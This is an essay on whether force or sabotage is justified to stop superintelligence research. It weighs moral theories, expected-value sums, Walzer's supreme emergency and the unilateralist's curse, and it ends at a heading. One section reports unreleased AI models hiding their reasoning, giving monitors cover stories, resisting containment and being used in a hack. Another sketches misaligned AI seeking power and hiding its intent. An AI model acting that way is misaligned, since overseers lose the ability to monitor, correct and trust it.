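# Whether Force Is Justified to Stop Another Actor's Dangerous Research

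## What has to be judged, and in what order

The question of whether force is justified to stop another actor's dangerous research arises when one party believes the work could cause a catastrophe, the people doing it disagree or carry on regardless, and persuasion seems to be failing. Governments have argued for decades over whether to use force against nuclear weapons programmes. A newer version of the question concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect that such a system would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods.

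Suppose a government learns that a laboratory abroad may be months away from a superintelligence. Its scientists think that nobody, including the laboratory, could control such a system. The laboratory's directors answer that they have safeguards and that the system will cure diseases. Their government adds that the research is legal and no business of foreigners. Nobody advising the first government knows how the research would turn out. One minister wants to sabotage the project before it finishes. Another points out that the intelligence reports are weak, that the scientists have disagreed for years, and that the laboratory's home country has nuclear weapons.

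Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that a government would act on such a fear today. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and tend to dismiss it as science fiction, sabotage might not end the project, and the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, are both nuclear powers. They think governments would be more tempted to act if a rival's AI were visibly going through an "intelligence explosion", a fast, self-reinforcing process in which AI builds better AI. A government that calls a foreign project a danger to humanity may also be protecting its own lead. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* analyses three scenarios and puts the probability of war low in absolute terms, but finds an attack relatively more likely when a state wants to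 keep a monopoly on human-level AI than when it wants to prevent one.

### Force, and who might use it

The first minister wants a coercive intervention, which means stopping or slowing someone's work by force, sabotage or threat, whether or not it physically hurts anyone. The definition is deliberately broad because wrecking equipment in an empty building injures nobody but still overrides the owners' decision and invites them to retaliate. The plan is also unilateral, because one actor would decide on it without the agreement of the others affected or of a body entitled to decide for them. Those others include everyone the superintelligence might kill and everyone who would suffer in a war that the sabotage set off.

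Preemptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen, and preventive force against a danger that is still developing and may never arrive. Nearly all force against AI research would be preventive, which is much harder to defend, so the minister will be inclined to call it preemptive on the grounds that the system is only months away. That description fits badly because a laboratory is not attacking anyone, its staff may sincerely expect to do good, and any harm would come from a design failure. There is also no moment at which the danger plainly becomes imminent. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an analyst at RAND, an American policy research organisation, notes that there is no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack, and finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's progress good enough to justify starting a war.

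Governments are not the only possible users of force, and the same act looks different depending on who commits it.

| Who acts | Against whom | What coercion would involve | What the actor could say for its right to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private person | An AI company | Violence or threats against people or property | Only personal conviction; the law forbids it |
| An AI lab | Another lab | Sabotage of a competitor's work | No public authority, and a commercial stake in the result |
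| A government | A lab on its own soil | Orders and seizures, with police behind them | Law that the lab could know in advance and contest in court |
| A government | A foreign project | Sabotage, threats or military attack | A claim of self-defence that the other state will reject |
| A coalition of states | A project that breaks a treaty | Inspection and pressure, with military force in reserve | Rules agreed beforehand, though a state that never signed will dispute them |

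All of these cases have some basis in reality. Someone has thrown a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. People who worry about AI have long argued over whether a careful lab should attempt a pivotal act, a single drastic step, usually imagined as taken with advanced AI, that stops all other projects from building dangerous AI. Between states, the best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explicitly provides for "Protective Actions" against a state that pursues superintelligence. Its notes allow narrowly targeted military action only after all other diplomacy has failed, and require it to stop once the threat has gone.

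Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known believers in the danger, thinks the difference between the top and bottom of the table is the one that matters. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) contrasts force that could come from anybody with force that people can predict and avoid, because it comes from a few sources whose rules anyone can learn. A tax collector and a bandit may both be backed by guns, but a person can pay the tax and be safe. The distinction is useful, but it describes a state that works well. One reader objected that governments also use force capriciously, and that Parliament's war against Charles I drew its legitimacy from norms the Crown was breaking.

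### Could AI research kill everyone?

The case for thinking so begins with how engineers make these systems. Yudkowsky explains that people write a fairly small program, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside the AI until it behaves as they want. Nobody chooses the numbers individually, and nobody can tell from them what the system will do next. This training rewards behaviour, and Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that shares its makers' goals may therefore act the same as one whose only goal is a high score, for as long as both are being scored.

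The next step concerns what a system with the wrong goals would do. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and power, and harder to reach after being switched off, so a capable system would have a reason to resist correction and to hide that it meant to. It might kill people without hating them, by taking the resources they live on, much as builders flood an anthill without any view about ants. The last step is that engineers would get no second try. They normally learn from failures, but a system far cleverer than they are might show no sign of trouble until they could no longer stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written at MIRI, concludes that loss of control, probably ending in extinction, is the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon.

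Every step has its critics. Some doubt the speed, because even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes anything. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can constructively define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can now conceive of, and he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. Others have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent system would arrive at good values by itself. Rendall and colleagues, who report these views, reply that philosophers dispute this and that a system might recognise what is right and not do it. People also disagree over whether developers would catch a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) before it could take control.

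Surveys do not settle how large or how near the risk is. In one from 2023, which Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts together put a 50% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and 40% of the researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Both figures are old for this field, and estimates of when human-level AI will arrive have quickly moved earlier since. The 40% figure is also not an estimate of extinction, because a system can seek power without killing anyone. Rose Hadshar, reviewing the evidence in the same year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

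Rendall and colleagues argue that even someone who thinks the danger is probably not real would be foolish to ignore it, because so much is at stake. That seems right as an argument for safety research and regulation. It is weaker as an argument for force, because attacking a nuclear-armed state also carries a modest chance of an enormous disaster, and by the same reasoning it would be foolish to ignore that risk.

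### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has not reached superintelligence, but it is close enough to worry people who build it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article in the news outlet Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside these two leading AI companies. Both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. A mathematician at Anthropic used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Unreleased models were also behind the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

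According to Mills, many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some have hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a cover story. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and added that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

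This testimony is anonymous, though it comes from people close to the work, and it is about control and release. It includes no estimate of the probability that anyone will die. The government in the example would also have trouble judging the danger for itself, because the most capable systems are now inside companies where outsiders cannot examine them. A foreign intelligence service would probably have to rely on the same sort of leaks, public demonstrations and company statements that a newspaper reader sees. The danger could be nearer than it looks from abroad, or much further off.

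### Three moral views and two arguments

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong according to their effects. It rules out no act in advance, but it does not automatically favour force, since the effects include retaliation, imitation and the loss of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) sets out a standard objection, a case called Transplant, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five. If there are no other effects, a consequentialist seems bound to approve.

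Most people recoil, and a deontological constraint expresses that reaction as a principle. It is a rule against a kind of act, such as killing, that holds even when breaking it seems to bring better results. In the strict version, it holds even if one killing would prevent many killings by other people. Rawling's *Deontology* contrasts this with consequentialism, since a consequentialist who thinks killing is bad will want as little of it as possible and may have to kill to achieve that. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and in the case of superintelligence the world could literally perish.

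Threshold deontology lies between the two. It holds that constraints apply until the harm to be averted is great enough. A threshold deontologist might forbid torturing one innocent person to save two others but permit it to save a thousand. Nobody has a good explanation for why the threshold should be a thousand rather than nine hundred, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats where to set it as the theory's main difficulty. In one variant, the threshold is higher for graver wrongs, which would make it easier to justify wrecking a machine than killing an engineer.

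The exact threshold hardly matters for extinction, because the death of everyone passes any threshold anyone has proposed. Philosophers' examples stipulate that the disaster is certain and that the terrible act will avert it, but no government looking at a foreign laboratory can be certain of either. Consequentialists and threshold deontologists therefore need much the same facts, including how likely the disaster is and whether force would prevent it. Only a strict deontologist can condemn a killing without asking about these facts, and even a strict deontologist may be able to accept sabotage that harms nobody.

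The argument for drastic action is that if a project is likely to kill everyone, almost any harm done in stopping it is smaller than the harm of letting it continue. Waiting for proof is also risky, because proof that a superintelligence is dangerous may come at the same time as the catastrophe. An actor who sees the danger clearly, and can stop it when others will not, would be putting their own innocence above the lives of eight billion people by holding back. On this view, if force is ever justified, it is justified here. Few people other than strict deontologists would forbid an act if the person doing it really knew that nothing else could prevent human extinction.

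One argument against this concerns the people who use the force. Almost everyone who has used violence for a great cause has thought the case exceptional. In a LessWrong discussion, *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, one participant holds that people who believe this of themselves are "nearly always wrong, and nearly always make things worse". The second part of the argument is that force changes those who use it, because they then have secrets to keep, enemies to fear and a past decision they need to believe was right. The erosion of judgement is this claimed effect, in which using force makes a person or institution readier to use it again and worse at judging when to do so. If the effect is real, it will soon change the confident actor described in the previous paragraph.

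People can accept the first argument's premise about extinction without accepting its conclusion. Yudkowsky, for example, expects superintelligence to kill everyone and wants a worldwide ban backed by military force, but he rejects private violence outright.

### The order of the tests

The expected effects of force come first, because a proposal that isn't expected to work needs no further discussion. Yudkowsky asks how sure a parent would have to be that a child had terminal cancer before starting to kill puppies. The degree of certainty is irrelevant, since killing puppies does not cure cancer. Likewise, an intervention that leaves the research to continue elsewhere does not remove the danger, however well founded the fear behind it.

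If an act would help supposing the danger is real, the next step is to examine the actor's confidence that the danger is real and that the act would work. After that comes the question of how an attack may damage the actor's judgement, since whoever estimates the odds beforehand will estimate them again afterwards, with more to defend. The historical record then provides an outside check, because states have attacked other states' weapons research before, and we can compare the results with what the attackers expected.

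Authority and alternatives come last, but either can rule out an intervention that has passed every earlier test. This particular actor may lack the authority to order it, or something short of force may remain untried. Whether such an alternative exists depends partly on the rival's own interests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model of rival superpowers to argue that a mutual moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's self-interest under certain conditions, and is more likely to do so the worse losing control is perceived to be. This disputes the common view that every state would do better under a joint halt but each would cheat. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that the government in the example might frighten the other side into an agreement by sharing the evidence that frightened its own ministers.

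## Putting the case for drastic action into a form that can be checked

The minister who wants to sabotage the foreign laboratory could set out the case like this:

1. If the research continues, it may cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction.
2. Force would make that catastrophe less likely, even after everyone has reacted to it.
3. Nothing milder would reduce the danger as much in the time left.
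4. The harm that force does is far smaller than the expected harm it prevents.
5. Therefore, someone with good reason to believe all this may use force without the consent of the people affected.

The case is hard to dismiss because it assumes little. The catastrophe only has to be possible, and the laboratory's staff can mean well. The minister doesn't have to be a consequentialist, since a threshold deontologist could accept every step.

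The test of confidence covers whether the research may cause a catastrophe and how far anyone should trust the minister's belief in the other premises. Whether force would reduce the danger depends partly on the historical record of how rivals have reacted to past attacks, and partly on how using force affects the attacker's judgement. The test of authority and alternatives covers whether something milder would work. It also addresses a gap just before the conclusion. Even if somebody ought to stop the laboratory, it does not follow that this minister or a competing company should be the one to do it. The remaining step is to compare the harms in premise 4, which takes some arithmetic.

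### The balance of risks

Call the probability of catastrophe *p* if nobody intervenes. An attack lowers it by *a*, because it stops or delays the research. The attack also raises it by *b*, because the other side may retaliate or rebuild in secret and in a hurry, and because both sides lose the trust they would need for an agreement. It raises it again by *e*, the extra risk from the erosion of the attacker's own judgement. A government that has got away with one act of sabotage might attack a harmless project next, or trust itself with an AI that nobody should build. After the attack, then, the probability is *p* − *a* + *b* + *e*. If *V* is the number of lives at stake and *C* is the direct harm of the attack, counted in lives, the balance is:

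**Expected lives saved = (*a* − *b* − *e*) × *V* − *C***

Most public argument about AI is over *p*, the probability of catastrophe, which no longer appears in the calculation. It still limits *a*, the amount of risk that force would remove, since nobody can remove more risk than there is. But a minister who proves that the laboratory has a 50% chance of killing everyone has not yet shown that *a* is above zero.

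Nobody has measured *a*, *b* or *e* for an attack on an AI project, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose the government's analysts think sabotage would lower the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points, because it would give other scientists a year to work on controlling such systems. They think the rival's reaction would add back 1.5 points. Eight billion lives are at stake, and the sabotage would kill 1,000 people. The result then depends on a number that the analysts have probably not estimated.

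| Erosion of judgement (*e*) | Net change in the risk | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls by 0.5 points | 39,999,000 saved |
| 0.25 points | Falls by 0.25 points | 19,999,000 saved |
| 0.5 points | No change | 1,000 lost |
| 1 point | Rises by 0.5 points | 40,001,000 lost |

"Expected lives" are an average over all possible outcomes, which obscures how odd the gamble is. If a thousand governments were in this position, all with *e* at zero, sabotage would save humanity in roughly 20 cases and cause an extinction that would not otherwise have happened in roughly 15. In each of the remaining 965, a thousand people would die and the sabotage would make no difference to whether humanity survives.

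The minister is right that the 1,000 direct deaths hardly affect the total. If the sabotage killed a million people, the gain in the top row would only fall from about 40 million lives to 39 million. Objecting only that people would be killed will therefore not persuade anyone who reasons this way. But each percentage point in the bracket represents 80 million lives, so an error of half a point in *a*, *b* or *e* is enough to wipe out the whole gain. It is hard to believe that any intelligence service could estimate an attack's effect on humanity's survival that precisely.

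Raising the stakes does not help settle whether to act. Some people would count future generations in *V*, which could make it a thousand times larger. The act would then gain 40 billion expected lives in the top row of the table and lose 40 billion in the bottom row. A larger *V* makes *C* negligible, but whether the act gains or loses lives still depends on the sign of the bracket that *V* multiplies.

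Even *C* is negligible only if the attack does not start a war, because *C* has to include the deaths in any conflict short of extinction, weighted by the probability of that conflict. A one-in-ten chance of a war that killed 400 million people would add 40 million to *C*, which alone would cancel the gain. A private person or a company probably has little chance of starting such a war, but for a government attacking a nuclear-armed state, these deaths may be the largest term in the calculation.

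Many philosophers distrust all calculations of this kind. The political theorist Michael Walzer (2006), in *Emergency ethics*, complains that the figures are too easy to juggle. In war and politics, he writes, people usually exaggerate their own benefit and minimise or ignore the other side's cost. They may even count harm to the enemy as a gain, beginning with soldiers in combat, then workers in war industries, and finally everyone who supports those workers. An attacker who thinks like this will overestimate *a* and underestimate *b* and *C*, and all three errors favour attacking.

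The complaint is a good reason not to act on the answer, but a weaker reason not to write the sum down, because a minister who must fill in every term cannot quietly treat *e* as zero. The sum does leave things out. Finlay (2023), in *Political Violence*, argues that violence not only injures its victims but also puts other people at the mercy of whoever commands it. An operator with drones over an Afghan province may be looking for a few militants but could kill anyone there, and everyone in the province has to live with that knowledge. A government that reserved the right to sabotage any laboratory it feared would hold a milder version of this power over researchers everywhere. A consequentialist could add this harm to *C*, but it would have to be enormous to matter beside 40 million lives.

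### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Strangely, the formula can favour a deadly attack even when *a* is very small. If we ignore *b* and *e*, an attack with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction saves 8,000 expected lives, so the formula favours it even if it is certain to kill 1,000 people. Any chance better than one in eight million would be enough. Counting future generations in *V* would lower this threshold much further. Philosophers discuss an extreme version as "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for a person's wallet and promises an astronomically large good in return. However little the person believes the promise, the stranger can always make up for the doubt by naming a larger good.

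People who fear superintelligence often answer that the objection to acting on tiny chances does not apply to them, because they think extinction is likely. That is a fair answer about *p*, the probability of extinction, but it does not address *a*, the amount by which an attack would reduce that probability. Even if extinction is more likely than not, attacking one of a dozen well-funded projects with the same goal may change the probability by one in a million, or not at all.

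One reply is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. This blocks the mugger's argument, but any particular cut-off looks arbitrary, and ignoring small risks leads to bad decisions when many of them add up to a large one. A better reply is that an action meant to prevent a disaster may also have a tiny chance of causing one. The scientists who built the first atomic bomb took seriously the possibility that it would set off a chain reaction in the whole atmosphere, and relied on their calculations to rule it out. The project had begun from fear of a German bomb, so a programme meant to avert one disaster carried a small apparent risk of a worse one. If a one-in-a-million chance that an attack prevents extinction counts in its favour, a similar chance that it causes extinction must count against it, and nobody can tell which of two such small probabilities is larger. This doesn't refute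 the mathematics, but the minister needs evidence that *a* is larger than *b* and *e* together, not just that *a* is above zero and *V* is huge.

### Supreme emergency

Someone who rejects the arithmetic can still reach the same conclusion through the idea of a "supreme emergency", which Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) introduced. In a supreme emergency, a community faces a danger that is both imminent and unusually horrifying. His example is Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* explains that Walzer defended the deliberate killing of thousands of civilians until roughly the end of 1941, while a Nazi victory seemed a real prospect. He condemned the bombing of cities after that, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

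In the later essay, Walzer describes two moralities that he cannot reconcile. In normal times, people have rights that leaders may not override, whatever the benefits. When a community's deepest values are "radically at risk", a "utilitarianism of extremity" applies, and its leaders may do whatever is militarily necessary, as long as they do not cause an even worse disaster.

Walzer's view resembles threshold deontology with a very high threshold. But a threshold deontologist thinks an act past the threshold is simply right, while Walzer thinks it is still a grave wrong, which the leader must commit and bear the guilt for. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, and some of them think the leader, and even the citizens, then owe the victims compensation. A minister who relied on Walzer could not claim that sabotaging the laboratory was simply right, and would have to answer to the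 people it harmed.

Extinction looks like the clearest possible supreme emergency. Walzer ranks the destruction of humanity as the only imaginable loss greater than the death of a community. But his one proviso is hard to apply to extinction, because no disaster is worse. The proviso has to concern probabilities instead, requiring that leaders not make extinction more likely. The argument then depends on *b* and *e* again, which the minister may have hoped to avoid by abandoning consequentialism.

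What makes an emergency supreme is unclear, and Finlay distinguishes three answers in Walzer's writing. The first is the number of people who would be killed or enslaved, but Finlay thinks ordinary morality can already weigh a finite number of deaths. The second is a community's loss of independence, although critics have pointed out that any state losing a war could then claim the exemption. The third, which Finlay finds most distinctive, is a danger to morality itself, since morality exists in the practices of particular communities and the Nazis meant to replace those practices with their own. He calls this kind of justification "supra-moral". Its weight is impossible to fix, because we can't use a morality to work out how much it is right to sacrifice for that morality's survival.

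If Finlay is right, *V* is not a number and nobody can complete the calculation. Force may still be necessary, and Finlay does not deny that leaders sometimes have to use it, but the minister can no longer claim that the good plainly outweighs the wrong. One could answer that human extinction is easier to quantify than Nazism because it consists of eight billion deaths, and this seems reasonable if the minister fears extinction. If the real fear is that a rival will use AI to dominate the world, the danger is to a country's independence and way of life. Finlay's difficulty then returns, as does the worry that every losing side could say the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dirty hands also accuses Walzer of conflating the loss of a way of life with massacre, which it considers far worse because communities have often adapted to foreign rule and sometimes flourished under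 it.

### From a war to a laboratory

Walzer's exemption concerns how a country already fighting an aggressor may fight. He is much stricter about when a country may strike first, and he rejects any attack that is "merely preventive". A country need not wait until the enemy is about to attack, but the enemy must show a manifest intent to injure and be making active preparations that make that intent dangerous, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. His model case is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and its president had announced that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel.

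The laboratory might meet the last of these conditions, and arguably the one about preparation, if preparing a dangerous machine counts. It does not meet the condition about intent, since its directors want to cure diseases. A defender of force can reply that intent makes little difference to the people who would die. That may be true, but the defender is then proposing a new principle for dangerous accidents and cannot rely on the authority of the old one.

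Philosophers argue about whether supreme emergency could cover threats without an enemy. In one example, poor farmers live so close to their pigs and ducks that a deadly new flu is emerging among them. The farmers know nothing about it, there is no time to explain, and the only way to stop a pandemic is to isolate them or force dangerous drugs on them. The laboratory's staff also mean no harm, but unlike the farmers they have heard the warnings and could stop, and there may be time to persuade them.

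The usual defences of the exemption do not transfer easily to such cases. *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* (Benbaji, 2010) sets out an objection from Daniel Statman. He imagines a small, decent country that can avoid extermination only by using weapons of mass destruction on a large, evil one. Most people who accept the exemption would allow this even if it killed more innocent people than it saved. So the exemption cannot rest on the number of lives saved. Statman tries to base it on self-defence instead, but concludes that this fails too, because a German street cleaner or child was not responsible for the threat from the Nazis. Self-defence would not let the United States deflect an asteroid from New York onto Libya either.

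A laboratory's engineers are more responsible for its work than the street cleaner was for the war. But if they sincerely believe the system is safe, it is unclear how much responsibility they bear, and a war over the laboratory would kill many people with as little responsibility as the street cleaner. Benbaji tries to defend the exemption by arguing that some killings are worse than others. The Nazis killed people in the belief that their victims had no moral worth, and preventing murders of that kind could justify causing a larger number of ordinary deaths. This may explain the wartime case, but it barely helps the minister, because nobody at the laboratory thinks the rest of humanity is worthless. For research that might go wrong by accident, the case for force has to depend on the number of lives at stake and the chance of saving them.

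### Where the threshold lies

Certain extinction would pass any threshold, so the minister's difficulty is how to treat a small change in its probability. In the worked example, with *e* at zero, sabotage lowers the risk by half a percentage point. The same figures can be described as saving 40 million lives, which is far past the threshold, or as killing a thousand people with a 98% chance of rescuing nobody, which sounds like a crime. Deontologists have only recently begun to ask how their rules should deal with uncertain outcomes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology.

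One proposal for simple cases is that a person who has a certainly permissible option should choose a doubtful one only if it is more likely than not to be permissible. Many people would say that leaving the laboratory alone is certainly permissible. If they are right, the minister should choose sabotage only if it is more likely than not to be permissible. The minister will reply that standing by while everyone dies is not certainly permissible. That reply has some merit, but it assumes that the sabotage would have saved them.

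The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another oddity near the threshold. Someone who is one endangered life short of it could put one more person in danger, and would then be permitted to kill an innocent person to save the whole group. A government could similarly help create the emergency it later uses to justify force, without noticing that it has done so. If it breaks off talks, milder measures become less likely to work, and if it speeds up its own AI programme, the situation becomes more urgent. According to the encyclopedia's entry on dirty hands, when leaders plead necessity but have made no effort to change the circumstances that forced their choice, the plea "should ring hollow".

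Setting the threshold higher for graver wrongs gives people little extra protection when the stakes are this large. Such a sliding scale may be equivalent to a consequentialism that gives extra weight to the harm one does oneself. Suppose the minister counts each person the sabotage kills as ten thousand. *C* rises to 10 million, but with *e* at zero the sabotage still comes out 30 million ahead. A moral rule that permits harm when the numbers are large enough will permit it here, unless someone challenges the estimates of *a*, *b* and *e*. This seems to me the main weakness of threshold deontology as a restraint on drastic action, though its defenders could answer that the only alternatives are consequentialism and letting everyone die for a principle.

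### Who declares the emergency

In August 1914, just after German troops entered neutral Belgium, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the Reichstag that Germany was in a state of necessity and that "necessity knows no law". He admitted that the invasion was wrong and promised to make amends once Germany had reached its military aims. But Germany had other ways to defend its territory, and neither its independence nor the lives of its people depended on crossing Belgium. His defense required both that the invasion was the only way to win and that Germany had to win, and neither was true. The minister's case requires the same two kinds of necessity, the first corresponding to the premise about milder measures and the second to the premise about catastrophe.

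Anyone can make a speech like this, including the other side. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether a country's enemies could also invoke the exemption. In the AI case they clearly could. The laboratory's home government might say that sabotage threatens its survival and claim its own emergency to justify retaliation. There is also no obvious reason to reserve the exemption for states. Walzer was much more sceptical when terrorists said they had no alternative than when governments did, but he later conceded that a group facing genocide might have a case. If the exemption depends only on the size of the danger, a private person who expects extinction can claim it too.

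People also tend to stretch exceptions meant for emergencies to cover lesser cases. The philosopher Henry Shue, a strong opponent of torture, once conceded that it might be permissible in extreme circumstances. After September 2001, many intellectuals accepted torture in much less extreme situations, and Shue withdrew the concession. He now thinks that stories about a captured terrorist and a ticking bomb belong to "dreamland", because the interrogators in them have a certainty that real interrogators never have.

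Defenders of the exemption reply that they can keep it narrow. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, argues that Walzer's version is already "tightly cabined", since it applies only when the war is just, defeat is imminent and would be morally disastrous, and the attacks are necessary to avoid it. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, finds that version too vague and proposes a stricter one, in which deliberately killing civilians is almost absolutely wrong. Bellamy (2022), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, doubts that even the original example qualifies. He argues that attacking civilians cannot be a military necessity, because sound strategy directs force against the enemy's military. If he is right, the most famous case for breaking the rules fails on effectiveness, as do many proposals to attack AI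 research.

Walzer's own safeguard is a standard of proof. He expects a claim of supreme emergency to meet the standard of a capital case, in which a jury looks for overwhelming certainty and would not convict on a 51 percent probability. A one-in-a-million danger would fall far short, and he wants people to be sceptical of leaders who are "too easily overwhelmed". But a government that waits for overwhelming certainty about a superintelligence may get it too late to prevent the destruction of the world, which is a far worse outcome than acquitting a guilty person. Someone who takes the danger seriously can reasonably ask for a lower standard. The lower it goes, however, the more depends on how well the person declaring the emergency can estimate the danger.

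## How far an actor's confidence can be trusted

Suppose a minister has read everything the intelligence service has and sincerely believes that sabotaging a laboratory would save lives. The minister's sincerity and research are some reason to trust that belief. But other governments could sabotage the laboratory too. If they have studied the danger and held back, the government that acts is the one with the most favourable view of sabotage. It may hold that view because it knows more than the others, or because it has made the largest mistake.

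### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. When many actors could each take a step alone, whoever takes it is likely to be the one who most overestimates its value. The idea comes from auctions, where every bidder guesses what an item is worth and the highest guess wins. Even if the guesses are right on average, the winner has probably paid too much. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done this and hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

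In the paper's model, the curse arises even though every actor cares only about the common good and their errors are as likely to be too low as too high. Each actor's estimate is the act's true value plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

Suppose that sabotaging the laboratory would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each government estimates this value with an independent error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A government wrongly attacks if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. If *p* is that 16% and *N* is the number of governments, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For five governments this is 58%, although each is right 84% of the time.

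| Governments able to act | Chance of a wrongful attack, independent errors | The same, if errors have a correlation of 0.5 | Estimate each should require, to bring independent errors back to 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | about 0.8 |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | about 1.4 |

The last column follows from the same formula. For five governments to do no worse together than one would alone, each may go wrong only about 3.4% of the time. Errors above 1.8 are about that rare, and since the true value is −1, each government must attack only when its estimate is above about 0.8. If a thousand private individuals could each commit the act, each would have to require an estimate of about 2.6. Bostrom and colleagues use a stricter standard, the threshold that gives the best average result when the act might be good or bad. That threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

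These numbers are in units of the typical error, so they matter more when estimates are rough guesses. In the illustrative calculation for the minister's plan, sabotage cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, before counting any erosion of judgement. If analysts usually misjudge such a change by two points, each of five governments should act only if it estimates a gain of more than 1.6 points, and the plan's half-point gain falls well short of that.

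Real governments' errors are correlated, because they read the same scientific papers, exchange intelligence, and have advisers who trained at the same universities. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) concedes this in a footnote. Correlation reduces the curse, as the table shows, because it makes a lone outlier less likely. If all the governments made exactly the same error, the chance of a wrongful attack would stay at 16% however many governments there were.

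However, correlation also makes agreement less reassuring. The 2013 paper notes that majority votes can tolerate some correlation, but a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance that a majority of the five governments would favour the harmful sabotage from about 3% with independent errors to about 11%. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives an extreme case in which 90% of a population take their opinion from one guru. A headcount would then show an overwhelming majority, even though only the guru has thought about the topic. A minister who says that every allied service agrees should therefore be able to say where each of them got its information.

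### Raising the bar, or letting the group decide

The simplest remedy is for the governments to pool their evidence before anyone acts. In the model this works very well, but a government planning sabotage has reasons not to tell others, and some evidence about dangerous technology is dangerous to share. People may also still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

Another remedy is for each government to correct its own estimate by asking what sabotage would be worth if everyone else had looked and decided against it. This needs no communication, so it suits secret decisions, but each government must guess how many others could act. If a government assumed that five were capable of sabotage when it was the only one, it would wrongly hold back 43% of the time from an act whose true value was +1. If there really are five and all of them are cautious, the loss is small, because only one has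 to be convinced. At least one would carry out the same act more than 98% of the time.

But one government's caution achieves little on its own. If one of the five attacks only when its estimate is at least 0.8, and the other four attack on any estimate above zero, the chance of a wrongful attack falls only from 58% to 52%.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, another LessWrong post, argues that informal discussions of the curse often leave out the assumption that actors naively follow their own estimates. Its example is a group of scientists, each deciding whether to publish a risky paper. One scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, which happens only if all the others think publishing is harmful. Suppose there are five scientists, each with evidence that points the right way three times in four. If only one favours publishing, the probability that publishing is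 good is about 4%, so that scientist should not publish.

But if everyone reasons like this, everyone stays silent whatever they think, so nobody can learn anything from their silence, and each scientist has reason to trust their own evidence again. The post proposes that scientists with favourable evidence publish only some of the time, which for a group of fifteen means about 15% of the time. This lowers the chance that a harmful paper comes out to about 43%, from 99% if everyone naively follows their own evidence. A majority vote lowers it to 2%. It is also hard to imagine a cabinet deciding at random whether to commit an act of war.

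Bostrom and colleagues also recommend deferring to the group even when one disagrees, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Actors could follow existing laws, hold a vote, or act only if they think a vote would go their way. Even letting the tallest person decide works nearly as well in their model as the more complicated calculations, because the decision no longer falls automatically to the most enthusiastic person. Deferring to national law doesn't help between countries, since the country that rates an act most highly is also the most likely to permit it. As a scientific precedent, they cite American microbiologists' agreement in 1974 to halt research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The halt lasted until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

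### When the majority is wrong

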